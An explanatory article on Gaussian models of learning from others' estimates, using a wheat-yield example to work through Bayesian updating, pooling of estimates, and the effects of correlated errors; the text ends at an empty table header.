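# Gaussian Models of Learning from Other People's Estimates and Choices

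## The model and a single update

Gaussian models of social learning describe how people estimate an unknown number from their own observations and other people's views. Everyone starts with the same beliefs about the number. Each person then makes a private observation, whose error follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution, and afterwards hears others' estimates or sees their choices. Economists and statisticians use these models to work out how far each person should revise their estimate, how fast opinions converge, and when disagreement can persist. The answers all build on the calculation of how one person revises a belief after one observation.

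Suppose two agronomists, A and B, want to know this year's wheat yield in a large field. Let θ be the field's yield minus the district average, in tonnes per hectare. Past records show that θ averages zero across fields, with a variance of 1, so about two fields in three lie within a tonne per hectare of the average. Agent B harvests one small test plot, whose yield differs from the whole field's by a random error with variance 1. Agent A harvests four such plots in different corners and averages them, which cuts the error variance to 1/4.

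The unknown quantity θ is the *state*. In general notation it has a normal distribution with mean μ0 and variance 1/τ0. Agent i's private observation is a *signal*:

s_i = θ + ε_i

The noise ε_i is independent of the state and normal with mean zero and variance 1/τ_i, where τ_i is the signal's *precision*. A higher precision means less noise. In the wheat example, μ0 = 0, τ0 = 1, τ_A = 4 and τ_B = 1.

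The *prior* is the distribution of θ before anyone harvests a plot. Strictly, the *common prior* is a single joint probability distribution over the state and all the signals, and every agent starts from it. If A and B had harvested the same plots, they would therefore hold the same belief, so any difference between their beliefs comes from a difference in information. Economists use this assumption far more often than they defend it. Morris (2008), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why economists readily accept that tastes differ between people but have been so unwilling to work with priors that do.

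The structure of the situation is also *common knowledge*, meaning that A and B both know the prior and both precisions, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. Only the signals are private. A missing link in this chain can change what people do, as in an example by the economist Ariel Rubinstein that Liang (2022) retells in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*. Two players gain from a risky joint move only when conditions are right. One of them learns that they are, and the players' computers then exchange automatic confirmations, each of which may get lost. However many messages arrive, some link in the chain is missing, and in equilibrium both players stay with the safe move. A theorem by the game theorist Robert Aumann also relies on common knowledge. It shows that people with a common prior cannot hold different estimates if those estimates are common knowledge.

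### One person, one signal

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density of each possible value of θ by the probability of the observed signal given that value. For normal distributions the two factors are proportional to exp(−τ0(θ − μ0)²/2) and exp(−τ_i(s_i − θ)²/2). Multiplying them adds the exponents, and collecting the terms that contain θ gives

−½ [(τ0 + τ_i)θ² − 2(τ0μ0 + τ_i s_i)θ]

Completing the square turns this into −½(τ0 + τ_i)(θ − x_i)², apart from a constant, where

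x_i = (τ0μ0 + τ_i s_i) / (τ0 + τ_i)

This is the exponent of another normal density, so after the signal, agent i's belief is normal with mean x_i and precision τ0 + τ_i. The mean x_i is the agent's *estimate*, the expected value of the state given what the agent knows. It is the average of the prior mean and the signal, weighted by their precisions.

Suppose A and B both get a reading of +2. Agent A's estimate is 4 × 2 / 5 = 1.6, with a variance of 0.2, and agent B's is 2 / 2 = 1, with a variance of 0.5. A's estimate is further from the district average because its reading is more precise. Diaconis and Ylvisaker (1979), in *Conjugate Priors for Exponential Families*, suggest treating the prior as an imaginary earlier sample, which here is one plot with a reading of 0. Agent A then averages four plots at +2 with one at 0, and agent B averages one plot at +2 with one at 0.

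Both estimates are closer to zero than the reading, so on average they understate how far the true value is from zero. In fields where the true value is +2, B's estimates average +1 and A's average +1.6. Across all fields, the variance of an agent's estimate equals the prior variance minus the variance left after the signal, which is 0.8 for A and 0.5 for B. Better-informed people therefore produce more widely scattered estimates, and someone with no signal would always estimate zero.

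### From an estimate to a choice

Suppose each agronomist must report a figure a and pays a penalty of (a − θ)², the squared error. To find the best report, write a − θ as (a − x_i) + (x_i − θ) and square it. The cross term vanishes on average, because x_i is the mean of the agent's belief, and the expected penalty is

(a − x_i)² + 1/(τ0 + τ_i)

No report can reduce the last term, and the other term is zero only when a = x_i. Baley and Veldkamp, in *Bayesian learning*, derive the same result for agents who repeatedly try to match a moving target. After a reading of +2, B's expected penalty is 0.5 for reporting the estimate of 1 and 1.5 for reporting the raw reading.

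An observer who sees the report can therefore read off the estimate, and can also work back to the signal:

s_i = x_i + (τ0/τ_i)(x_i − μ0)

A report of 1 implies a reading of 2 if it comes from B and 1.25 if it comes from A. An observer who thought B had A's precision would infer a reading of 1.25 from B's report instead of 2, so the precisions, like the prior, have to be common knowledge.

The penalty does not have to be exactly quadratic for this to work. Under an absolute-error penalty, the best report is the median of the belief, which for a normal distribution is also its mean. If the penalty per tonne were three times as large for underestimates as for overestimates, B would report the 75th percentile, about 0.48 above the estimate. That margin is the same for every reading, so an observer who knew B's penalties could subtract it.

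Treating choices as plain estimates is more misleading when people have motives besides accuracy. Liang analyzes a game in which two agents want their choices to be close to the state and to each other. If each signal is exactly as precise as the prior and the two aims count equally, each agent puts a weight of one third on the private signal, compared with one half if only accuracy mattered. Someone who took these choices for plain estimates would underrate the evidence behind them. A choice between a few options, such as whether to harvest early, reveals only a range in which the estimate lies.

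### Two meanings of "correlated signals"

A and B harvested different plots with unrelated errors, yet their readings are correlated. Both contain θ, so a rich field tends to give both of them a high reading. Vives (2007), in *Aggregation of information in simple market mechanisms*, notes that when errors are independent, the covariance between any two signals is simply the variance of the state. Dividing by the standard deviations of the signals gives the unconditional correlation, the one that holds before anyone knows θ:

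corr(s_A, s_B) = √[ τ_A/(τ0 + τ_A) × τ_B/(τ0 + τ_B) ]

Each fraction under the root is the weight that one agent puts on their private signal. In the example, the correlation between the two readings is √(0.8 × 0.5), or 0.63, but it is zero among fields whose true value is exactly +1.

This correlation lets each agent predict the other's reading. After a reading of +2, agent B expects θ to be +1 and so expects A's reading to be +1 too, with a standard deviation of 0.87. If A then announces a reading of +1, B's estimate does not change.

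*Noise correlation*, written ρ, is the correlation between the two agents' errors when the state is held fixed. It would arise if A and B weighed their grain on the same faulty scale, or if their plots shared a patch of unusually good soil. The covariance of the signals then becomes 1/τ0 + ρ/√(τ_A τ_B). Noise correlation changes how much weight each signal should get, whereas correlation that comes only from the state needs no correction because the prior already accounts for it.

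An observer cannot tell from the readings alone whether the errors are correlated. With the example's precisions and ρ = 0.2, A's readings have a variance of 1.25 across fields, B's have a variance of 2, and their covariance is 1.1. Independent errors with variances of 0.15 and 0.9 would give the same figures if the prior variance were 1.1. Telling the two cases apart requires the true yields or outside knowledge of the errors.

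### What normality gives and what it excludes

The normal model is easy to work with because the estimate is a linear function of the signal and the remaining variance does not depend on the signal's value. Both properties carry over to any number of jointly normal quantities, so a model with hundreds of agents reduces to linear algebra. Chamley (2020), in *Notes on Information and Coordination*, stresses that the constant variance lets an agent calculate the gain from a signal before receiving it. For example, a second plot would cut B's variance from 1/2 to 1/3 whatever it yielded, so under a squared-error penalty it is worth harvesting if it costs less than 1/6.

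Diaconis and Ylvisaker proved that if the noise is normal and the estimate is linear in the signal, the prior must be normal or put all its weight on a single point. Estimates can also be linear with other kinds of data, but the variance after the update may then depend on the signal. Suppose someone is learning an unknown proportion and has a beta prior, the usual choice for proportions, with parameters 1 and 9. The expected proportion is 0.10 and the variance is 0.008. One success raises the expectation to 0.18, consistent with a linear rule, and the variance to 0.012.

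In the normal model, evidence never makes anyone less certain. Chamley contrasts this with a model that has only two possible states, where it can. Someone who gives one state a probability of 0.9, and then receives a contrary signal that is right four times in five, lowers that probability to 0.69. The normal model cannot represent this kind of loss of confidence, which is common.

The Gaussian model also handles outliers oddly. If A's four plots averaged +10, almost nine standard deviations from the value expected under the prior, A's estimate would be +8, with the usual variance of 0.2. A sensible agronomist would check the weighing scale. If A's errors instead followed a Cauchy distribution with scale 0.5, which is bell-shaped but has far fatter tails, the same reading would move the estimate only to about +0.2, because a very large error would be much more probable than a true value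 near +10. *Imprecision Attenuates Updating* (Vaeth, 2025) traces the general result to Philip Dawid, who showed in 1973 that when noise has sufficiently heavy tails, extreme observations are in effect rejected and beliefs return to the prior. *Bayesian Heavy-tailed Models and Conflict Resolution* (O'Hagan and Pericchi, 2012) reviews fifty years of work on such conflicts between sources of information.

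Without normality, the estimate need not lie between the prior mean and the signal. Chambers and Healy prove in *Updating Toward the Signal* that any combination of prior mean, signal and estimate is possible, even when the error is symmetric and independent of the state, if the distributions are otherwise unrestricted. For example, if the prior mean is 0 and the error is +4 or −4 with equal probability, a signal of 1 means that θ is −3 or 5. If the prior rules out −3, the estimate is 5, which is above both the prior mean and the signal.

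Chambers and Healy show that the estimate lies between the prior mean and the signal whenever the prior and the independent error both have symmetric, single-peaked densities. Vaeth adds that a less precise signal pulls the estimate less, whatever the signal's value, if the logarithm of the prior density is also concave, which rules out fat tails in the prior. Vaeth compares the precision of two signals by how fast their error densities fall away from zero. A signal that is more informative in the broader sense of being more useful for every decision does not necessarily pull the estimate more.

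The qualitative lessons of the wheat example therefore hold well outside the normal case, but the exact weights and the constant variance do not. A smaller problem, which Vives points out, is that a normal variable can always turn out negative, which makes little sense for a price or a quantity. Modellers usually accept this and choose parameters that make negative values rare.

### Origins

The normal update is an example of conjugate updating in Bayesian statistics, in which the prior and posterior belong to the same family of distributions. Diaconis and Ylvisaker cite Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's 1961 treatment of conjugate priors and note that actuaries had used linear Bayesian prediction since 1920 under the name credibility theory.

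In economics, Vives starts from Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that every trader holds some information that only prices and trade can pass on efficiently. Roy Radner's theory of teams, published in the early 1960s, studied people who share a goal but must each act on separate information. Baley and Veldkamp point to the "islands" models of Edmund Phelps in 1970 and Robert Lucas in 1972, where producers see the price of their own good but cannot tell whether demand for it has risen or all prices have. Chamley (2010), in *Bayesian Tools*, identifies the two-state model and the Gaussian model as the main tools for studying how people learn from one another. In that setting, an agent's signal is often someone else's estimate or choice, and the agent has to work out what that person saw.

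## Two agents with unequal precision: who moves toward whom

An agronomist who reports an estimate to a colleague has already pulled it toward the prior. Suppose A, who harvested four plots, and B, who harvested one, tell each other their estimates. If their errors are independent, each can work out what the other saw and combine it with their own reading, so both arrive at the same figure.

### Recovering the signal and pooling

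The formula that turns a report back into a signal can be rearranged to give A's evidence, which is the signal multiplied by its precision:

τ_A s_A = (τ0 + τ_A)x_A − τ0μ0

When A reports 0.8, the right-hand side is 5 × 0.8 − 0 = 4, so A's four plots averaged 1. B learns as much from this report as from seeing A's harvest.

Weatherson (2021), in *Mixing Expert Opinion*, defends this procedure as a general way of listening to experts. In one example, an urn holds 25 white and 25 black marbles. Someone marks one marble, puts it in a jar with nine others taken at random, and shows the jar to an expert, who cannot tell which marble has the mark. An expert who gives a probability of 0.7 that the marked marble is white must have counted seven white marbles. Weatherson argues that the listener should update on the fact that seven of the ten marbles are white, and that anyone who refuses has given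 up Bayes' rule for ordinary evidence too.

Someone who saw both agronomists' readings would form the *pooled estimate*, which averages the prior mean and the two signals by precision:

x_AB = (τ0μ0 + τ_A s_A + τ_B s_B) / (τ0 + τ_A + τ_B)

Replacing each signal with the expression recovered from the estimate gives

x_AB = [(τ0 + τ_A)x_A + (τ0 + τ_B)x_B − τ0μ0] / (τ0 + τ_A + τ_B)

In the wheat example this is (5x_A + 2x_B)/6.

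We subtract the prior once because both estimates already include it, so adding them counts it twice. If the prior is an imaginary plot with a reading of 0, A averages five plots and B averages two, but both averages include the same imaginary plot, so together they have six distinct plots. Because the prior mean is zero here, the subtraction only changes the denominator, from 7 to 6.

Zeckhauser (1971), in *Combining Overlapping Information*, solved a harder version, in which two investigators report the means of overlapping samples but cannot tell which observations they share. If the samples contain 30 and 40 observations, with 10 in common, there are 60 distinct observations, but the two means together are only as informative as about 54.5 independent observations. The prior is an easier kind of overlap because both agents know exactly what it contributed, so they can remove the duplicate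 without losing information.

Wu, Imbiriba and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian data fusion with shared priors*, give the general rule for M agents, which subtracts the prior M − 1 times. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2024), in *Updating on the evidence of others*, prove a version that does not need normal distributions. The listener multiplies their own distribution by the speaker's, divides by the speaker's prior, and rescales so that the total is one. The result is what the listener would have believed after seeing the speaker's evidence, as long as the two bodies of evidence are independent given the unknown quantity and both people agree on how probable the evidence is under each value of that quantity. For normal densities, multiplying adds the exponents and dividing subtracts the prior's exponent, which gives the formula above.

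### How far each agent moves

The split is simplest with a *flat prior*, the limit in which τ0 shrinks to zero and the agents know nothing about the field beforehand. Each estimate then equals the agent's own reading, and the pooled estimate is (τ_A x_A + τ_B x_B)/(τ_A + τ_B). Subtracting each agent's starting point gives

A's movement = τ_B/(τ_A + τ_B) × (x_B − x_A)

B's movement = τ_A/(τ_A + τ_B) × (x_A − x_B)

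The distance each agent moves is inversely proportional to its precision. If A is four times as precise as B, A covers a fifth of the gap between them and B covers four fifths. For example, if A starts at 1 and B at −1, they meet at 0.6, so A moves down by 0.4 and B moves up by 1.6.

The better-informed agent, A, still moves toward B's estimate, because B's plot is one of the five they harvested and A has not seen it. A should keep its own estimate unchanged only if B's reading carries no information or if A already knows the answer exactly.

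An informative prior breaks the fixed ratio. A's movement becomes

x_AB − x_A = τ_B/(τ0 + τ_A + τ_B) × (s_B − x_A)

and B's has the same form with the letters exchanged. Baley and Veldkamp write all normal updating this way, as a weight multiplied by the news, which is the gap between a signal and the current estimate, since that estimate is also the agent's forecast of the signal. In the wheat example, A goes one sixth of the way from x_A to B's reading, and B goes two thirds of the way from x_B to A's reading. Over many fields, the typical movement (its standard deviation) is 0.18 for A and 0.58 for B.

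Each agent is therefore moving toward what the other saw, which can be in the opposite direction from what the other said.

### Four exchanges

Suppose A's plots averaged 1, so A first says 0.8. The outcome depends on B's reading. In these three exchanges, A and B each speak before hearing the other.

| B's reading | B first says | Both settle at | A's movement | B's movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
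| −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.3 | +1.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | +0.2 | 0 |
| 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.93 | +0.13 | +0.13 |

When B's reading is −1, the two estimates lie on either side of the meeting point. B has less evidence and moves farther, as common sense suggests.

When B's reading is 2, only A moves. B already expected A's plots to average 1, so B learns nothing new from A's announcement. A does learn from B's announcement, because A expected B to read 0.8. An onlooker who sees A move all the way to B's estimate might conclude that B is the expert.

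When B's reading is 1.6, both say 0.8, and on hearing this both go up to 0.93. Neither has heard a figure above 0.8.

In the fourth exchange, A speaks and B does not reply, so only B learns. If B's reading is −1, B moves from −0.5 to 0.5, and A stays at 0.8. B's variance falls from 0.5 to 0.167 while A's remains 0.2, so B, who began with less information than A, now has more. Knowing that B has updated gives A no reason to move, because A's best forecast of B's new estimate is A's own estimate, 0.8.

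If B replied with the new figure of 0.5, A should adopt it outright, because it already includes A's plots. But A might mistake this figure for the estimate B held before hearing from A. A would then infer a reading of 1 from B's plot and move to 0.83, counting its own four plots twice.

### Why agreement is evidence and averaging falls short

The third exchange makes sense because both agents had discounted their readings. B's plot showed 1.6, but B halved it because a single plot is weak evidence against the district's record. A expected B's plot to show 0.8 and B to report 0.4, so B's report of 0.8 was higher than A expected. B likewise expected A to report 0.64 and heard a higher figure. Each agent had discounted partly for lack of evidence, and the other's report supplied some of that evidence.

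Any statement from B above 0.4 would have raised A's estimate, even one below A's own 0.8. If B had said 0.5, A would have inferred that B's reading was 1 and moved up to 0.83. With these precisions, the pooled estimate falls outside the range between the two agents' estimates in about 28 percent of fields.

Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, use "synergy" for the corresponding effect with probabilities, where other people's opinions can push a person's probability beyond anyone's original one. They argue that averaging is defective because it can never produce synergy, though they grant that synergy may look like a defect in an updating rule. In Weatherson's marble example, suppose the nine unmarked marbles are replaced at random before a second expert looks, and both experts say 0.7. The listener should then say 0.84.

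The direction of the push depends on the prior. Satopää (2017), in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, imagines two doctors who each put a patient's chance of being healthy at 0.9, one having seen only a scan and the other only a blood test. Satopää concludes that someone who saw both results would be more confident than either doctor, which is true if the results were reassuring. Suppose the two tests are independent given the patient's true health. If half of similar patients are healthy, Weatherson's formula for independent evidence gives a combined probability of 0.99, and if 80 percent are healthy, it gives 0.95. But if 95 percent are healthy, each result lowered the doctor's estimate, and the combined probability is 0.81.

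Averaging the two estimates counts the prior twice, so the result is too close to the prior mean. The table gives the average squared error over many fields in the wheat example for several ways of using the two estimates.

| Estimate | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| B's alone | 0.500 |
| Simple average of A's and B's | 0.225 |
| A's alone | 0.200 |
| Average weighted by each agent's total precision, (5x_A + 2x_B)/7 | 0.184 |
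| Pooled estimate, (5x_A + 2x_B)/6 | 0.167 |

The simple average is worse than ignoring B. Weighting by precision helps, but the average still does not use all the information in the forecasts. Satopää proves that no average with fixed positive weights on two or more differing forecasts can use all of it, whatever the distribution.

The gap between the averaged and pooled estimates widens as the group grows. If ten agronomists each harvest one plot and each gets a reading of 1, all ten estimate 0.5. Any average of their estimates is also 0.5, however many agronomists there are, but the pooled estimate for ten is 10/11, or 0.91. Wu and colleagues also analyze what happens when a central computer multiplies the agents' distributions without dividing out the prior, as it may have to when sensors that track a moving target have too little bandwidth to send their priors. For the ten agronomists,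 the computer would report 0.5 with a precision of 20, when the correct values are 0.91 and 11. The error disappears as the prior becomes flat, which is why averaging by precision is exactly right in that case.

Someone who has only the weighted average can correct it by scaling up its distance from the prior mean, which forecasters call *extremizing*. In the wheat example, the right scaling factor is 7/6. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) recommends a linear correction of this kind for forecasts of any quantity.

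The repair requires knowing the prior mean. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, give an example in which a listener needs nothing else besides the forecasts. Two experts forecast the sum of two independent normal numbers, each with mean μ, and each expert sees one of them. If μ is 3 and the numbers are 4 and 5, the experts forecast 7 and 8. A listener who knows μ can add the forecasts and subtract 2μ to get the exact sum, 9. For a listener who does not know μ, they show that averaging has the best guaranteed performance, and here it gives 7.5. They also compare the methods across a wide class of situations in which each extra signal adds less than the one before. With two experts, averaging always captures at least 71 percent of the improvement over the prior that full information would bring. Knowing the prior mean and extremizing raises the guarantee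 to 76 percent. Averaging is therefore reasonable for someone who knows very little about where the forecasts came from, but A and B know much more.

Agreement adds evidence only if the two people saw different things. Suppose every bias of a coin is equally likely beforehand. Someone who sees one flip land heads puts the probability of heads on the next flip at 2/3. If two people both say 2/3 after separate flips, the combined answer is 3/4. If they watched the same flip, it remains 2/3, as *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) points out. Partly correlated errors fall between these two cases. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, show that enough shared information can make even the plain average too extreme.

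### What each agent has to know

To infer B's signal from B's estimate, A needs to know B's precision and prior, and that B applied Bayes' rule and reported the result honestly. A can be badly wrong about any of these.

A uses B's precision twice, to recover B's reading and to weigh it. Suppose B says −0.5 and A wrongly believes that B also harvested four plots. A infers a reading of −0.625, gives it the same weight as A's own, and moves to 0.17 instead of the 0.5 that A would reach with the correct precision. Philosophers of disagreement usually discuss a different problem, in which an agent does not know the other's precision at all.

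If A is wrong about B's prior, A can mistake a coincidental match between their estimates for evidence of a higher yield. Suppose B privately expected this field to yield 0.8 above average, got a reading of 0.8, and reports 0.8. If A assumes that B's prior mean was 0, A infers a reading of 1.6 and moves from 0.8 to 0.93. If A had known B's prior mean without adopting it, A would have stayed at 0.8.

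If B does not use Bayes' rule, A's inversion corrects for an adjustment that B never made. For example, if B simply announces the raw reading of −1, A infers a reading of −2 and settles at 0.33 instead of the correct 0.5.

A must also be able to recover B's information from B's estimate. Lichtendahl and colleagues note that a listener can do this only if different evidence always leads the expert to different reports. A normal estimate meets this condition, but one rounded to the nearest tonne would not.

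For a single simultaneous exchange, that is all the knowledge required. A need not know whether B knows A's precision, because B's first estimate does not depend on it. The longer chain of common knowledge matters when A wants to interpret what B says next or to be sure that B has reached the same figure.

People can supply some of the missing knowledge. If B says "0.8, with a variance of 0.5", A can subtract the prior precision of 1 from B's total precision of 2 and learn that B's signal has a precision of 1. Pettigrew and Weisberg suggest that a listener may know a speaker's prior because a scientific field has a conventional one or because the speaker mentions what they used to think. If the listener doesn't know the speaker's prior, multiplying the two distributions without dividing by that prior amounts to starting from a blend of both priors. Pettigrew and Weisberg defend this when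 the speaker's prior reflects insight that the listener lacks. A and B started from the same district records, so blending their priors would only count those records twice.

A simpler remedy, recommended in the blog post *Share likelihood ratios, not posterior beliefs*, is to report the evidence instead of the estimate. In its example, Jane and James both start out 80 percent sure that a coin is fair, and know that an unfair one would land heads 75 percent of the time. Jane gets five heads in five flips and puts the chance that the coin is unfair at 65 percent. James gets four heads in his own five flips and puts it at 39 percent. Averaging their estimates gives 52 percent, but the combined nine heads in ten flips give 83 percent. They could have avoided this mistake by sharing their counts. Similarly, if B says "one plot, 1.6 above average", A needs to know only how much a single plot can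 be trusted, not B's prior or arithmetic.

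## When agents share the same errors

Even when B reports the raw evidence, A needs to know whether their errors share a source. Pooling by precision assumes that the errors are independent, but they are correlated if both agronomists weighed their grain on the same faulty scale. The right weights then depend on the noise correlation, ρ, as well as the precisions.

### The best weights for two signals

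Start with a flat prior, and let σ_A and σ_B be the standard deviations of the two errors, which are 0.5 and 1 in the wheat example. With a weight of w on B's reading and 1 − w on A's, the combined error is (1 − w)ε_A + wε_B. Its variance is

V(w) = (1 − w)²σ_A² + w²σ_B² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ_Aσ_B

Setting the slope of V to zero gives the weight on B with the smallest variance:

w = (σ_A² − ρσ_Aσ_B) / (σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B)

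Substituting this back into V gives the smallest variance itself:

V = σ_A²σ_B²(1 − ρ²) / (σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B)

When ρ is zero, these formulas reduce to weighting by precision. When the errors are normal, the weighted average is also the Bayesian estimate, so it uses all the information in the two readings. *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method* (Lista, 2016) describes how physicists use the same formula to combine measurements from different experiments, and traces the general method to the 1930s. Forecasters usually credit the method to a 1969 paper by J. M. Bates and Clive Granger, as *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) does.

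In the wheat example, the weight on B is (0.25 − 0.5ρ)/(1.25 − ρ) and the joint precision is (5 − 4ρ)/(1 − ρ²).

| ρ | Weight on A | Weight on B | Joint precision | Result if A reads 2 and B reads 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 5 | 2.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 4.4 | 2.14 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 2.00 |
| 0.8 | 4/3 | −1/3 | 5 | 1.67 |
| 0.95 | 1.75 | −0.75 | 12.3 | 1.25 |

As ρ rises from 0 to 0.5, B's reading adds less and less information, until at 0.5 it adds none and the joint precision has fallen to 4, the precision of A's reading alone. Above 0.5, the weight on B's reading is negative and the joint precision rises again. At ρ = 0.8, the joint precision is the same as it would be with independent errors.

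Winkler (1981), in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, solved the problem for any number of sources, assuming that their errors are jointly normal with mean zero. Each source's weight in the combined estimate is proportional to the sum of its row in the inverse of the error covariance matrix. Winkler showed that the combined belief is quite sensitive to how strongly the sources depend on one another.

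### When the other person adds nothing

The weight on B is zero when ρ = σ_A/σ_B, which is 0.5 in the example. This happens if B's plot was one of A's four. B's reading then equals A's average plus that plot's deviation from the average, which is unrelated to A's error. Since B's reading only adds noise to A's average, A should ignore it and B should adopt A's average.

With independent errors, a less precise colleague's reading always deserved some weight. Here, B's reading is informative to someone who has not heard from A, but it gives A no new information.

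### Moving away from someone's view

A negative weight is easiest to understand when the correlation is perfect (ρ = 1), so that B's error is always twice A's. Suppose A reads 2 and B reads 3. The true value must then be 1, which makes A's error 1 and B's error 2. A should therefore move down from 2 to 1 on hearing B's higher figure.

The same reasoning works with imperfect correlation. The gap between the readings, s_B − s_A, equals ε_B − ε_A, so the true yield cancels out. With a flat prior, the gap can help A only by predicting A's own error, and the prediction is

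expected ε_A = (ρσ_Aσ_B − σ_A²) / (σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B) × (s_B − s_A)

The fraction is minus the weight on B. At ρ = 0.8 it is 1/3, so if B reads one tonne higher than A, A's reading is probably a third of a tonne too high.

For example, suppose both agronomists use the same moisture meter to correct their harvest weights for water. B relies on it entirely. A uses it for half the grain and dries the other half in an oven, so A's figure contains only half of the meter's error. Let the meter's error have a variance of 0.8, and let the remaining errors have variances of 0.05 for A and 0.2 for B. The total variances are then 0.25 and 1, as before, and ρ is 0.8. If B's figure is higher than A's, the meter probably reads high, and half of that error is still in A's figure. A should therefore lower the estimate, moving away from B's.

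A should move away from B's estimate only if B's error tends to be a magnified version of A's, and B's imprecision alone doesn't ensure that. At ρ = 0.8, when A's error is 1, B's is 1.6 on average. At ρ = 0.5 it is 1 on average, so A can't learn anything about its own error from the gap between their estimates. Below 0.5, B's error averages less than 1 when A's is 1, and A should move toward B.

Shared errors can overturn the earlier result about agreement. With the informative prior and independent errors, readings of 1 and 1.6 raised both agents' estimates from 0.8 to 0.93. The same readings raise them only to 0.88 at ρ = 0.2 and leave them at 0.8 at ρ = 0.5. At ρ = 0.8 both estimates fall to 0.67, because B's higher reading is evidence that A's was too high.

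A source with a negative weight can be as useful as one with a positive weight. Lista discusses a measure of a source's importance that does not depend on the weight's sign, the share of the joint precision lost when the source is removed. For B, that share is 20 percent at ρ = 0, zero at ρ = 0.5, and 20 percent at ρ = 0.8.

### A shared source of error

In many cases a shared source affects everyone equally. Suppose A and B use the same scale, and its error c, with variance σ_c², goes into both readings in full. Each reading is then θ + c plus a separate error, and the covariance of the total errors is σ_c². The noise correlation is therefore

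ρ = σ_c² / (σ_Aσ_B)

If the scale's error has a variance of 0.1, then ρ is 0.2 and the separate errors have variances of 0.15 for A and 0.9 for B. Lista shows that the best weights depend only on the separate errors, which here gives A six times the weight of B. Averaging with these weights reduces the variance of the separate errors to 0.129, for a total of 0.229. The 0.1 from the scale remains under any weights that sum to one, because both readings contain the same c.

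An error that both agents carry in full never leads to a negative weight, because its variance cannot exceed A's total error variance, and so ρ cannot exceed σ_A/σ_B. Negative weights arise only when one agent carries more of the shared error than the other, as with the moisture meter.

Shared observations work in the same way as a shared scale. If A averages n_A equally precise observations, B averages n_B, and m of these are the same, then

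ρ = m / √(n_A n_B)

In Zeckhauser's example, two investigators have samples of 30 and 40 observations with 10 in common, so ρ is 0.29. The best weights on their estimates are 0.4 and 0.6, in proportion to the 20 and 30 observations that only one investigator has. If B has the smaller sample, the weight on B's estimate falls to zero when A has seen all of B's observations, which is the greatest possible overlap.

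Clemen (1987) studied the same problem, under the same title as Zeckhauser, from the position of a decision maker who believes that experts' opinions are dependent because the experts share information. Clemen worked through a normal version and a Bernoulli version, in which each observation is a success or a failure. In the normal version, the information lost to overlap is the same whatever people report, but in the Bernoulli version it depends on the reports. For example, two people might each see two flips of a coin, with one flip seen by both. If one reports two heads and the other reports one, the shared flip must have been heads, and a listener can reconstruct all three flips. If both report one head, the shared flip could have been either heads or tails, and the listener learns only as much about the coin as from two flips, one head and one tail.

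Correlation also arises when people copy one another, but then it depends on who has seen whose choices.

### How many independent sources a group is worth

Suppose n sources are equally precise, with error variance σ², and every pair has the same noise correlation ρ. By symmetry, the best weights are equal. The variance of the average is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

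[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

The average of k independent sources would have a variance of σ²/k. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of independent sources*:

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

When ρ is positive, k approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ as n grows. In the shared-scale model, ρ is the share of each source's error variance that comes from the common error. The ceiling exists because averaging more sources shrinks the separate errors toward zero but leaves the common error at its full variance, ρσ².

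| Number of sources | Effective number at ρ = 0.05 | At ρ = 0.2 | At ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| No limit | 20 | 5 | 2 |

When the correlation between sources' errors is ρ = 0.2, a hundred sources are about as informative as 4.8 independent ones, and adding more sources can never raise that figure above 5. Even a correlation of 0.05, which would be hard to notice in a small record of past errors, makes a hundred sources only as informative as about 17 independent ones.

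Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, developed this idea under the name "equivalent independent experts". They assumed a joint distribution for the sources' errors, focusing mainly on the multivariate normal case. They showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and derived what they called "remarkably low" upper bounds on the set's precision.

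They also showed that the value of further sources can fall quickly, and that even unlimited sources can be worth much less than knowing the truth. For example, a second plot with an independent error would cut B's expected squared error by 1/6, but if the two plots' errors have a correlation of 0.2, it would cut it by only 1/8. With only the prior, the expected squared error would be 1. Knowing the truth would eliminate all of it, while unlimited plots whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.2 would eliminate only 5/6.

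Reducing the correlation may therefore help more than adding people. At ρ = 0.2, doubling a group from 10 to 20 raises its effective number from 3.6 to 4.2, while halving ρ in the original group of 10 raises it to 5.3. Jacobs (1995) makes a similar case in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* for training procedures that produce experts with relatively independent opinions.

The ceiling also depends on everyone having the same exposure to the common error. Suppose a scale's error adds c to the estimates of half of a very large group and 2c to the estimates of the other half. The averages of the two halves approach θ + c and θ + 2c, so twice the first average minus the second approaches θ. This calculation requires knowing which half each person belongs to and how large their exposure is.

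### The trouble with estimating ρ

All these formulas treat ρ as known, but as the wheat example showed, readings alone do not reveal it. Estimating ρ requires comparing past readings with the true yields, and the record may be short. According to *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989), Pierre-Simon Laplace derived a formula for combining two estimates as early as 1818 but concluded that it was unusable because the distribution of the errors was unknown.

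Suppose the true ρ is 0.8 and the agronomists estimate it from 20 past seasons. The standard error is about 0.08, so estimates of 0.72 and 0.88 would both be unsurprising. Even if the agronomists know both precisions exactly, these estimates imply weights on B of −0.21 and −0.51.

Larger mistakes can make combining the readings worse than ignoring B. The table gives the actual error variance in the wheat example for several weightings.

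| Weighting | True ρ = 0.2 | True ρ = 0.5 | True ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
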